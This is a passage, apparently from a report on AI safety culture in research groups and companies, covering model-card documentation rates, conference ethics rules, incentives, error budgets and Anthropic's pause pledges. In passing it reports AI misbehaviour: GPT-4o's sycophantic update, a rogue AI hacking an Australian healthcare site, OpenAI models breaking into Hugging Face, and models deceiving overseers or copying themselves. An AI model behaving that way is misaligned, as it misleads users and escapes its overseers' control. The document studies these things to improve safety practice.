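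The effect on habits may matter more than the time saved. A group with one person to spare could test only about 20 of the 40 runs by hand, and the runs it skipped would tend to be those closest to a deadline. Once testing is part of the pipeline, skipping it takes deliberate effort. The 2 hours must include reading some of the model's answers, because an automatic test finds very little if nobody looks at it.

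Evaluations also need computing time. The Center for AI Safety runs a cluster of 256 A100 processors, chips specialised for training and running models, which AI safety researchers can use for free. The cluster is large by the standards of a university laboratory but tiny compared with what frontier developers have. Researchers have used it for dozens of papers, so there is clearly demand, but the number of papers doesn't show whether any deployed model became safer.

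A group leader can do something similar with her own machines by setting the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors, to reserve a tenth of the processors for safety runs. Other jobs can use that share while it is idle but must release it when a safety run arrives. OpenAI's Superalignment team had been publicly promised compute and, according to Kahn, still had to keep asking for it. With a reservation, anyone who wants the processors for other work has to ask instead.

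### Safe defaults and a record of decisions

Defaults matter because they apply even when nobody is paying attention. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 text on factory machinery that recommended designing machines so that workers must complete the safety step before continuing the task. The equivalent in a research group is a launch script that will not start a large run until someone has entered its planned evaluations and the name of the person who can halt it. An automatic halt when a filter flags sampled outputs might have caught the OpenAI run whose output became sexually explicit overnight.

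Inspect creates isolated environments without network access by default, so a model under test cannot reach the internet unless someone has deliberately allowed it. File formats are a larger example. An older format for storing models allows a file to run hidden code on the computer that opens it. The newer safetensors format holds only the model's numbers and a description of them, and since late 2023 it has been the default for saving models in the main software library of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that safetensors is among the most common labels in a snapshot of 2.9 million public models. Probably few of the people who saved those models thought much about the danger of hidden code.

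People will sometimes have good reasons to override a default, so the group also needs a record of who did it and why. Kroll and colleagues point out that engineers of physical systems often keep a design history file, which records decisions that affect safety. Software tools save every change to the code automatically, but developers record decisions about goals and requirements haphazardly, if at all. A laboratory's version history might show that a student loosened a data filter on 3 March, but not that her supervisor asked her to or that a colleague objected. For most cases like this, it would be enough to add one line to a shared log with the decision, who made it and the evidence they had.

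### What model cards and datasheets were for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed a more formal record in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, training and test data, measured performance and limitations. Mitchell's team argued that people choosing a model had no way to understand its effects before they deployed it. The team wanted these people to be able to compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, so it asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people.

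Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in the same year. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they advise against.

A complete model card for the health-care model that underestimated Black patients' needs would have stated that the developers used past spending as a proxy for illness, and broken down the results by race. Either entry might have led a hospital or the developers to ask whether the model was biased.

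### Which parts stay empty

Many developers write no model card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found none for 60% of 55,280 models on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 75,000 models as of October 2022. About 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to check which sections the 32,111 cards contained.

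| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In model cards, developers describe how they built a model far more often than where it fails. The share of cards with a training section was also rising, while the share with a limitations section was falling.

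Later studies find that more models have cards, but the gap is much the same. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found model architecture and evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards, but out-of-scope uses in only about 60%. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and three-quarters had some safety-specific field. But many of the safety sections contained only general warnings that a model may produce harmful content, with no description of how anyone had tested the model or what went wrong.

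Erfan and colleagues examined 97,940 models and found, on average, under 20% of the model-card information they looked for. That figure probably overstates how much is missing. Their software searched for machine-readable information and found a meaningful description for just 211 models, which suggests it missed a good deal of ordinary prose.

Dataset documentation looks worse. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites Kapitsaki's analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.47% described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

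The time it takes to write a model card doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Liang and colleagues report that a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. But Hugging Face found in its own research that users consider the limitations and uses sections the hardest to write. An author can copy the training settings from a file but has to test the model to learn its limitations, so an empty limitations section may mean that nobody ran the tests.

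The benefits are uncertain too. In one batch of those 42 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% after the new cards appeared, while downloads of comparable models did not change significantly. In the other batch, the new cards made no visible difference, perhaps because the following weeks included Thanksgiving. Even in the first batch, the rise in downloads does not show that people used the models more carefully.

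The environmental sections are a small test of Nosek's second level. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Making the section effortless clearly got it into the cards of people who used those tools. But the text matched the tools' template exactly, so it isn't evidence that the developers had thought about energy use.

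*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tried using a language model to extend this approach to the rest of the card. Withholding a model's research paper left considerably more sections empty. Software can therefore save a group the typing, but someone still has to run the tests and write down the results. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) presented DocML, a tool that guides authors as they write and update a card instead of writing it for them.

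Chae and colleagues found a pattern that bears more directly on culture: among their 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered, but cards from the same developer resembled one another. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that top-ranked models had fuller cards, since they compared popular models with the whole site, including thousands that hardly anyone uses. Among popular models, documentation seems to depend less on how many people need it than on each developer's habits.

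### Documents that people use to decide

Kroll and colleagues doubt that fuller model cards alone would make AI safer. They argue that a document can do very little by itself, and becomes crucial "if and only if" people use it to work through design choices, evaluations, releases and responses to incidents. They say researchers still have to study in real organisations whether model cards improve communication and reduce risk. They warn that a large amount of irrelevant or incorrect paperwork can be worse than none, because it hides who exercised discretion and where risk built up. A group may also fill in every field just to look compliant.

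Drafting the limitations section before a model is released lets the group act on it. If a student writes it the evening after the release, she may describe a serious flaw accurately, but users already have the files. If she drafts it a week before the release meeting, and her supervisor has to say which of the listed flaws the group will accept, that flaw can lead the group to delay the release. She also has a reason to run the missing tests, since she will have to explain the gaps in front of her colleagues.

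"If and only if" is too strong. A hospital can read a card and reject the model even if the developer wrote the card as a chore and never looked at it again. Kroll and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that documentation gains power by carrying information to institutions outside the developer. But the hospital needs to know which patients the model failed on and how often, and a developer who never uses its own cards has little reason to find out.

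## Community practices: conferences, peer review and cooperation between groups

The organisers of a large machine-learning conference can influence thousands of research groups at once, because researchers in this field publish mainly at conferences and need accepted papers to get jobs and grants. The organisers don't manage these groups and can only decide what authors must submit, what reviewers look for, and what happens to a paper that worries them. Such rules also train newcomers, since a conference submission may be the first time anyone asks some doctoral students to write down whom their work could hurt.

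### The NeurIPS broader-impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that they foresaw no consequences. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate team of ethics experts.

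It was unclear how much a paper's acceptance depended on its impact statement. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the conference warned authors it might reject papers on ethical grounds but promised not to reject any solely because of its impact statement. They read 300 statements in random order and sorted the contents by hand, stopping when further statements added little. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, used cruder methods, mostly counting words, on all 1,898 accepted papers.

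The average statement was 169 words long, about one paragraph, and 10% of papers effectively opted out. Both figures varied greatly by subject:

| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis, and few university groups could spare people for that. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, the vast majority spent under two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one hour. About one in six sought outside help.

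In the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, 24% of statements discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Some authors listed only benefits. Others wrote that the consequences would depend on how people used the method, which applies to nearly all work in the field. Ashurst and colleagues found a similar positive slant, with synonyms of "strength" in 60% of statements and synonyms of "limitation" in only 37%. Counting words misses a lot, since an author who mentions a use in medicine probably means it as a benefit without calling it one.

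These results are poor if the aim was careful foresight. They look better if the aim was to get researchers to consider the question at all, because three-quarters of the theory papers included a real statement even though their authors were allowed to skip it. But authors usually write these statements after finishing the research, and neither study could show that writing one had changed anyone's project. Ashurst and colleagues also caution against judging the idea by its first year, when authors had little guidance and few examples.

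### The checklist and the reproducibility programme

The next program chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist has questions such as "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" In line with the principle of a just culture, an author can answer no without having the paper rejected for it, and the chairs told reviewers to reward honesty about limitations and harms.

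The change also had drawbacks, because discussion of harms now had to compete with results for space within the page limit. The chairs added a ninth page and encouraged authors to use it for societal impact, but authors could use it for another experiment instead. Because discussion of harms could now appear anywhere in a paper, it also became harder for outsiders to measure whether authors were including it.

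The checklist grew partly out of an earlier effort to make results reproducible, so that another researcher with the same code and data gets a similar answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019, which included a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist. The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019.

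That is a large change for a single year, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of it the programme caused. Code sharing was already becoming more common. If it would have risen by 10 percentage points anyway, the programme was responsible for at most 15 of the 25. The organisers also introduced all three parts together, so the figures can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the code policy, which seems the more likely cause. A link to code also does not guarantee that the code runs or produces the numbers in the paper.

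Even so, the code policy probably changed habits more than the impact statement did. A reviewer can check in a minute whether an author has supplied code, whereas judging a forecast of harm takes time and expertise. Sharing code also benefits the author, because other researchers can build on the work and cite it.

Openness helps safety when it lets outsiders test a developer's claims, but it can also help attackers, for example if a group publishes everything about a model trained to find flaws in software. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics asks for enough information to reproduce results and for safeguards on the release of models with a high risk of misuse. When the two conflict, the group still has to decide which matters more.

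### What the conferences require in 2026

The checklist is still mandatory, according to the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook. Authors need not include a section on broader impacts, but they should consider possible harms and can discuss them anywhere within the page limit. The organisers encourage authors to submit code but don't require it. The May NeurIPS (2026) newsletter announced that authors in the evaluations and datasets track must now include machine-readable "responsible AI" information with every dataset. The conference is also trying out an official track for papers that test whether published results hold up.

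ICML, another of the largest conferences, instead requires a separate impact statement outside the page limit. For authors whose work raises only familiar issues, the organisers supply two stock sentences, which acknowledge that the work has many potential consequences and add that none "must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can paste these in without thinking, which makes symbolic compliance very easy. In the organisers' defence, the 2020 statements suggest that many authors with nothing particular to report would otherwise write a paragraph of filler. ICML also warns authors that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper. Its author instructions go a little further on code than the NeurIPS handbook, because the organisers consider reproducibility and the availability of code when choosing papers.

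The checklist has spread to research on language processing. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for that field's main conferences, based its own version largely on the NeurIPS one. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, the organisers have published each accepted paper's completed checklist as an appendix, and they can reject a paper without full review if its answers are misleading, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Publishing the checklists takes little effort and makes the answers matter more, because an author's colleagues and future employers can now check them.

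### Who flags a paper, and what happens next

At NeurIPS and ICML, ordinary reviewers flag papers that raise ethical concerns, and ethics reviewers then comment on them. Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but program chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS's call for ethics reviewers (2026) described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Its ethics reviewers suggest ways to reduce harm, and the organisers have invited authors whose papers were rejected on ethical grounds to revise and resubmit them.

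The system depends on the first reviewers to notice papers that raise ethical concerns, and they are not very good at it. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about 880 submissions to two separate committees to see how far they would agree. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers on ethical grounds and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. That is more than the overlap of about 0.6 papers expected from random flagging (23 × 22 ÷ 880), but each committee flagged only about one in seven of the papers the other flagged.

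The number of reviewers also limits ethics review. ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions and 56 ethics reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). NeurIPS asks each of its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers. At that rate, ICML's 56 could have reviewed 280 papers once each, or 1.1% of submissions. Ethics reviewers cannot check every paper thoroughly, so a group leader should not take the absence of a flag as evidence that her group's work is harmless.

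Rejections on ethical grounds are rare. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that ethics review at NeurIPS in 2021 led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection. The process may be weak, or authors may fix most problems when someone points them out. The paper also notes that earlier studies looked at single review cycles or at ethical practice in general, and did not examine whether ethics reviews shape research. Conditional acceptances show at least some effect, since authors had to respond to the concern before they could publish.

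### What the field rewarded before the rules

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, provides a baseline of the field's priorities before these rules, against which any shift can be judged. The researchers annotated 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 line by line, recording what each paper presented as a merit of the work. They identified 59 values, of which the most frequent were performance, generalization (working on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects.

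In 2020, by contrast, Ashurst and colleagues found at least one synonym of "negative" in 80% of statements. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Birhane's team read influential papers for meaning, whereas Ashurst's team searched for words in text that every accepted author had to include. Together they show that a rule can get most authors to mention a subject that leading papers had nearly always left out, but not that researchers began to value it. A better test of whether the field's values have changed would be to code recent highly cited papers as Birhane's team did, leaving out any passage that a conference requires.

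In 2023 the ACM, an association of computing researchers and professionals, urged universities, companies and governments to adopt a safety culture for algorithms (Curry, 2023, *ACM Pushes For Safety Culture In Algorithm Design*). It pointed to aviation and medicine, where organisations collect data on mistakes to guide later work, and called for better testing, audits and monitoring. A researcher can cite this appeal when she asks her department for an incident log, but the department does not have to agree.

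### Whose concerns count as safety

A shared norm is harder to establish when researchers disagree about what it should protect people from. Some concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause, such as wrongly denying people jobs, freedom or public services, while others concentrate on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists examples of the second kind: models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves without permission, or help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

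Kroll and colleagues argue forcefully for the first camp. They think harm depends on how people and institutions use a model, so they want researchers to study real deployments, and they doubt that a better-aligned model is enough to make a hospital or a court safe. They call talk of risk "from AI" a distraction. They also object that people worried about extinction form an organised and influential community that has settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignores work from outside.

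Researchers in the second camp can accept nearly all of that description of present harms and still think it leaves out the worst danger. Safety engineers have usually improved designs by learning from accidents, often terrible ones, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone or permanently took control away from people. Such events also attract too little preventive effort, since rare disasters are easy to ignore and a company gets no visible reward for preventing one. If the chance of such a disaster is even modest, it is a mistake to wait for documented victims as evidence.

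The disagreement depends partly on how much anyone can know about systems that do not yet exist, and partly on whether attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other. The criticism from Kroll and colleagues is persuasive against a developer that talks about the distant future while neglecting patients its model misjudges today, but much weaker against someone who tests whether a current model will help an attacker. Some cases involve both kinds of harm. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Live Science, mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. That is both a loss of control over a model and an existing system interfering with a public service.

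The dispute affects which hazards a group lists more than how it should handle them. A team that builds credit-scoring models has good reason to test them for discrimination but little reason to test whether they could help someone make biological weapons, while a frontier developer needs to do both. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics covers misuse, weapons, security, discrimination, surveillance and the environment, among other things, but has no heading for loss of human control. Reviewers who rely on its headings may therefore overlook the hazard that most worries the second camp.

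### Cooperation between rivals

Conference rules apply to a frontier developer only when it submits a paper. It can release a model on its own website without peer review. The developer's competitors are the companies best able to judge such a release, and the nuclear industry offers one example of companies inspecting one another.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. That accident happened partly because a relief valve stuck open and misled the operators about the state of the reactor. Much the same thing had happened in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The institute therefore circulates reports of events among its members as well as inspecting their plants.

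About every two years, a team of institute staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at a site. They watch people work, interview them, and compare what they see with the industry's best practice as well as the legal minimum. The team gives its findings to the company's chief executive, and the institute grades the plant. The public does not see the grade, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. A government regulator with the power to shut a plant down backs up this system.

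The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Bhardwaj describes AI companies the same way, arguing that a reckless launch by one puts pressure on the others to follow. He proposes nuclear self-regulation as a model for companies that want to act before they suffer legal and reputational damage, though he still considers government regulation essential.

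AI companies resemble nuclear utilities in sharing a reputation, but their commercial positions differ. In 1979 most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so letting another utility's engineers inspect a plant carried little commercial risk. A researcher from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal of commercial value. Nuclear inspectors also had decades of operating experience to compare plants against, which nobody has for the newest AI models. AI developers could reduce the commercial risk by having an independent body employ the inspectors, though they would lose some of the knowledge that working peers bring.

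Felstead, a lawyer, lists several ways for developers to cooperate directly: testing each other's models, sharing incidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, setting standards, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public, so an outsider can't tell whether a near miss at one company has ever changed a procedure at another.

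Felstead's main concern is American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, and detailed exchanges could reveal commercially sensitive plans. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what they allow, and Felstead proposes that the US government provide it or that Congress create legal protection for genuine safety work. Either step would matter most for pauses, because they directly affect what companies sell, and the companies that most need to pause together are often the closest competitors.

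Sharing near misses should be easier. Suppose a model under test reaches the internet through a badly configured file server, and an engineer notices before it does any harm. Other developers need to know which setting was wrong, what the engineer noticed and how she fixed it, but not the model's abilities, price or launch date. A neutral body could remove the company's name but keep enough technical detail for other teams to check their own servers. The company that reports still takes a small risk of embarrassment, and benefits only if its rivals report too. Membership in a reporting scheme therefore needs to include a duty to report, or the companies with the most to hide will learn from others' reports without contributing their own.

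Employees, like executives, can press for norms. The July 2026 employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* was an attempt to establish one for the whole field. A letter cannot bind a company, and signing one is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work on a launch. But companies compete for the people who sign such letters, so losing their goodwill could hurt a company. The letter will have become a norm when a developer that ignores it has to explain that decision to its own staff, and struggles to recruit if they find the explanation poor.

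## Incentives: credit, deadlines and the decision to release

Researchers who sign a letter about safety may still skip a safety test if running it could prevent them from publishing a paper. Kroll and colleagues describe how incentives shift effort towards a system's capabilities and away from assessing its risks, because people see risk assessment as adding cost and delaying projects. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because people put their time into work that earns them credit.

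### What researchers and managers gain from speed

Academic credit usually goes to whoever publishes first. If a doctoral student spends three weeks checking how people could misuse her method, another group may publish the same result before her, and the check brings her little credit, especially if she finds no problem. Journals that accept papers before the results are known reduce this pressure, but a supervisor can act sooner by naming whoever ran the safety tests as an author.

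Promotion has a similar bias. A manager can list the models she launched but not the accidents her caution prevented, because nobody knows whether they would have happened. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to create senior safety roles and reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything. A promotion committee could ask each candidate for a problem she caught and the decision it changed. It would have to check the answers, or candidates would start collecting trivial objections. Such a reward also does little for someone who expects retaliation for objecting.

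Staff who own shares in their employer benefit when the company grows. They would also lose money in a disaster, but a launch can move the share price within days, while harm may take years to appear, and by then they may have sold. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries made banks defer part of senior staff's bonuses, so that the banks could withhold the money if losses emerged later. An AI company could defer some of its executives' shares and cancel them after a serious failure that staff had warned about.

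Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Growth and share ownership arrived together, so we can't tell from these accounts which strained the culture more.

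Launch targets give managers a reason to accept weak evidence. Kroll and colleagues cite Boeing, which under business pressure suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version had key differences that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A company can reduce this pressure by waiting until it has the safety results to announce a launch date.

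Deadlines affect even the smallest groups. Conference dates are fixed and experiments overrun, so the group drops whatever it scheduled last, which is often the safety check. It could freeze its results a week early and use the week for checks, though the freeze will slip too unless the supervisor enforces it. Publishers can do more by removing deadlines. A student who misses a conference deadline may wait months for the next suitable one. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* takes submissions at any time, so an extra week of checking delays a paper by only a week.

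### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The new version flattered people and endorsed harmful ideas, a fault researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI later gave a fuller account of what its staff knew before the release. Offline evaluations, run before the public gets a model, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about changes in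 tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

The favourable results were less independent than they looked. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. Many people enjoy flattery at first, so training on their immediate reactions would encourage it. The flattery would then register as an improvement in an A/B test of whether users liked the result. Only the testers were judging something other than users' immediate approval.

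Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. He is right about this release, but a company can't cancel a launch every time somebody feels uneasy. OpenAI could have asked the testers which replies had bothered them and built a quick test from those. A few dozen conversations in which the user is plainly wrong might have been enough for the test.

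OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the release, as a stopgap, and then withdrew the update. According to the journalist Carl Franzen, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability and personality as concerns that can block a launch. OpenAI also committed to stopping a launch based on qualitative signals, such as testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

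Outsiders can't easily tell how well the rule has held. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The launch was blocked over the model's behaviour, but the halt came two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, when another reckless launch would have been unusually damaging.

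### Error budgets

Under OpenAI's rule, managers still decide, shortly before a launch, whether a concern is serious enough to stop the launch. An error budget, which Kroll and colleagues take from site reliability engineering, settles part of that question in advance.

Suppose a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time over any 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for 43.2 minutes, which is its error budget. While some of the budget remains, developers can release as often as they like. If an outage of 25 minutes on the 4th and another of 20 minutes on the 19th bring the total to 45 minutes, new features wait and engineers work on reliability until the first outage is more than 30 days old. The budget permits some risk, and teams don't have to argue about caution before every launch.

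A research group has to count something other than downtime, such as large training runs that started without their planned evaluations, monitoring filters that failed for more than an hour before anyone noticed, and test environments that gave a model network access by mistake. It might allow itself three such events a quarter. After a fourth, it would start no new large runs until it had fixed the causes, though repairs and safety tests would continue.

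The group would need to change the original scheme in two ways. First, some events should have no allowance, since a laboratory that leaks a dangerous model's files should stop work the first time. Second, it is safer to count only what automatic logs record and leave out voluntary reports. If every mistake a researcher reports brings her colleagues closer to a halt, she has a reason to keep quiet, which would undermine a just culture.

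Leaders have to agree to the budget before they know which project it will stop. Just before a release, the drawbacks of waiting are obvious and the risk from that one release looks small. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. A manager might accept that risk every time, but over 20 independent releases the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. She is much more likely to do that calculation when she sets a rule for the year than when she decides about a single launch. If the head of the laboratory then suspends the rule the first time it delays her own paper, nobody else will take it seriously. The written review after any override should therefore be open to the whole group.

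### Would a careful group lose to a careless rival?

A leader who accepts all this may still object that a careless competitor will release first and win the customers, recruits and credit. The objection is realistic. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

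In a simple model, two groups each choose to be careful or fast. Each gets 3 points if both are careful, but only 2 if both are fast, because neither gains a lead and both run more risk. If only one is fast, it gets 4 points and the careful group gets 1. The table shows one group's points, first with no penalty for accidents and then when it loses 2 points for being fast, through liability or lost trust.

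| The group's choice | Rival careful, no accident cost | Rival fast, no accident cost | Rival careful, accident cost of 2 | Rival fast, accident cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If no points are deducted for accidents, a group scores higher by being fast, whatever its rival does (4 points rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). Both groups therefore choose to be fast and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If points are deducted for accidents, a group scores higher by being careful, whatever its rival does (3 points rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0).

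Being fast earns 1 extra point in each of the first two columns, so an expected loss of more than 1 point reverses the choice. If haste brings a 10% chance of an accident, care is the better choice only if the accident would lose the group more than 10 points. Where harm falls on outsiders who can't trace it or sue, the group's expected loss may be close to zero. Courts can raise that loss, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (November 2026) reported that AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. Even strict liability deters less when the damages from a disaster would be far more than the company could pay.

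Care can also earn points by helping a company recruit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead the other company about the practice's importance. In the example, a recruiting advantage worth 0.6 points and an expected loss of 0.6 points from accidents would together be enough to make care the better choice.

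Rivals also compete more than once. Suppose a group goes fast while its rival is careful, and the rival responds by going fast in every later round. Compared with staying careful, the group gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each later round. Staying careful is then at least as good if the group values each round at least half as much as the one before it. The threat of retaliation deters going fast only if each side can see what the other did, which is one reason for independent evaluators and industry peer review. It fails if a company believes that whoever wins the current round will stay ahead for good, and some people at frontier developers may well believe this.

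The example also assumes that releasing sooner always brings an advantage. OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users and had to withdraw it within days of release, so skipping another week of testing gained the company very little.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. Keeping that promise might have meant pausing while competitors carried on. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without this unilateral commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

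Anthropic's revised policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. In it, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This argument has some merit, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and every developer can believe that about itself.

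Critics were unpersuaded. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current chatbots can do. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the signatories included both people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up. "Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

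A commitment made in advance, such as an error budget, is useful because it holds when keeping it becomes difficult, and Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that it would have competitors. It may have had good reasons to change its mind, but outsiders will trust its next promise less.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause frontier development collectively. Tech Trenches wrote that a pledge that depends on every rival joining in "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". In November Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. It delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable successors.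 La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and security.

These steps are evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding pledge. Tech Trenches points out that they are hard to verify, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one. The blog still accepts that some delay took place, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Holding back a model is easier for a company with a lead, whereas the 2023 pledge would also have applied when Anthropic was behind.

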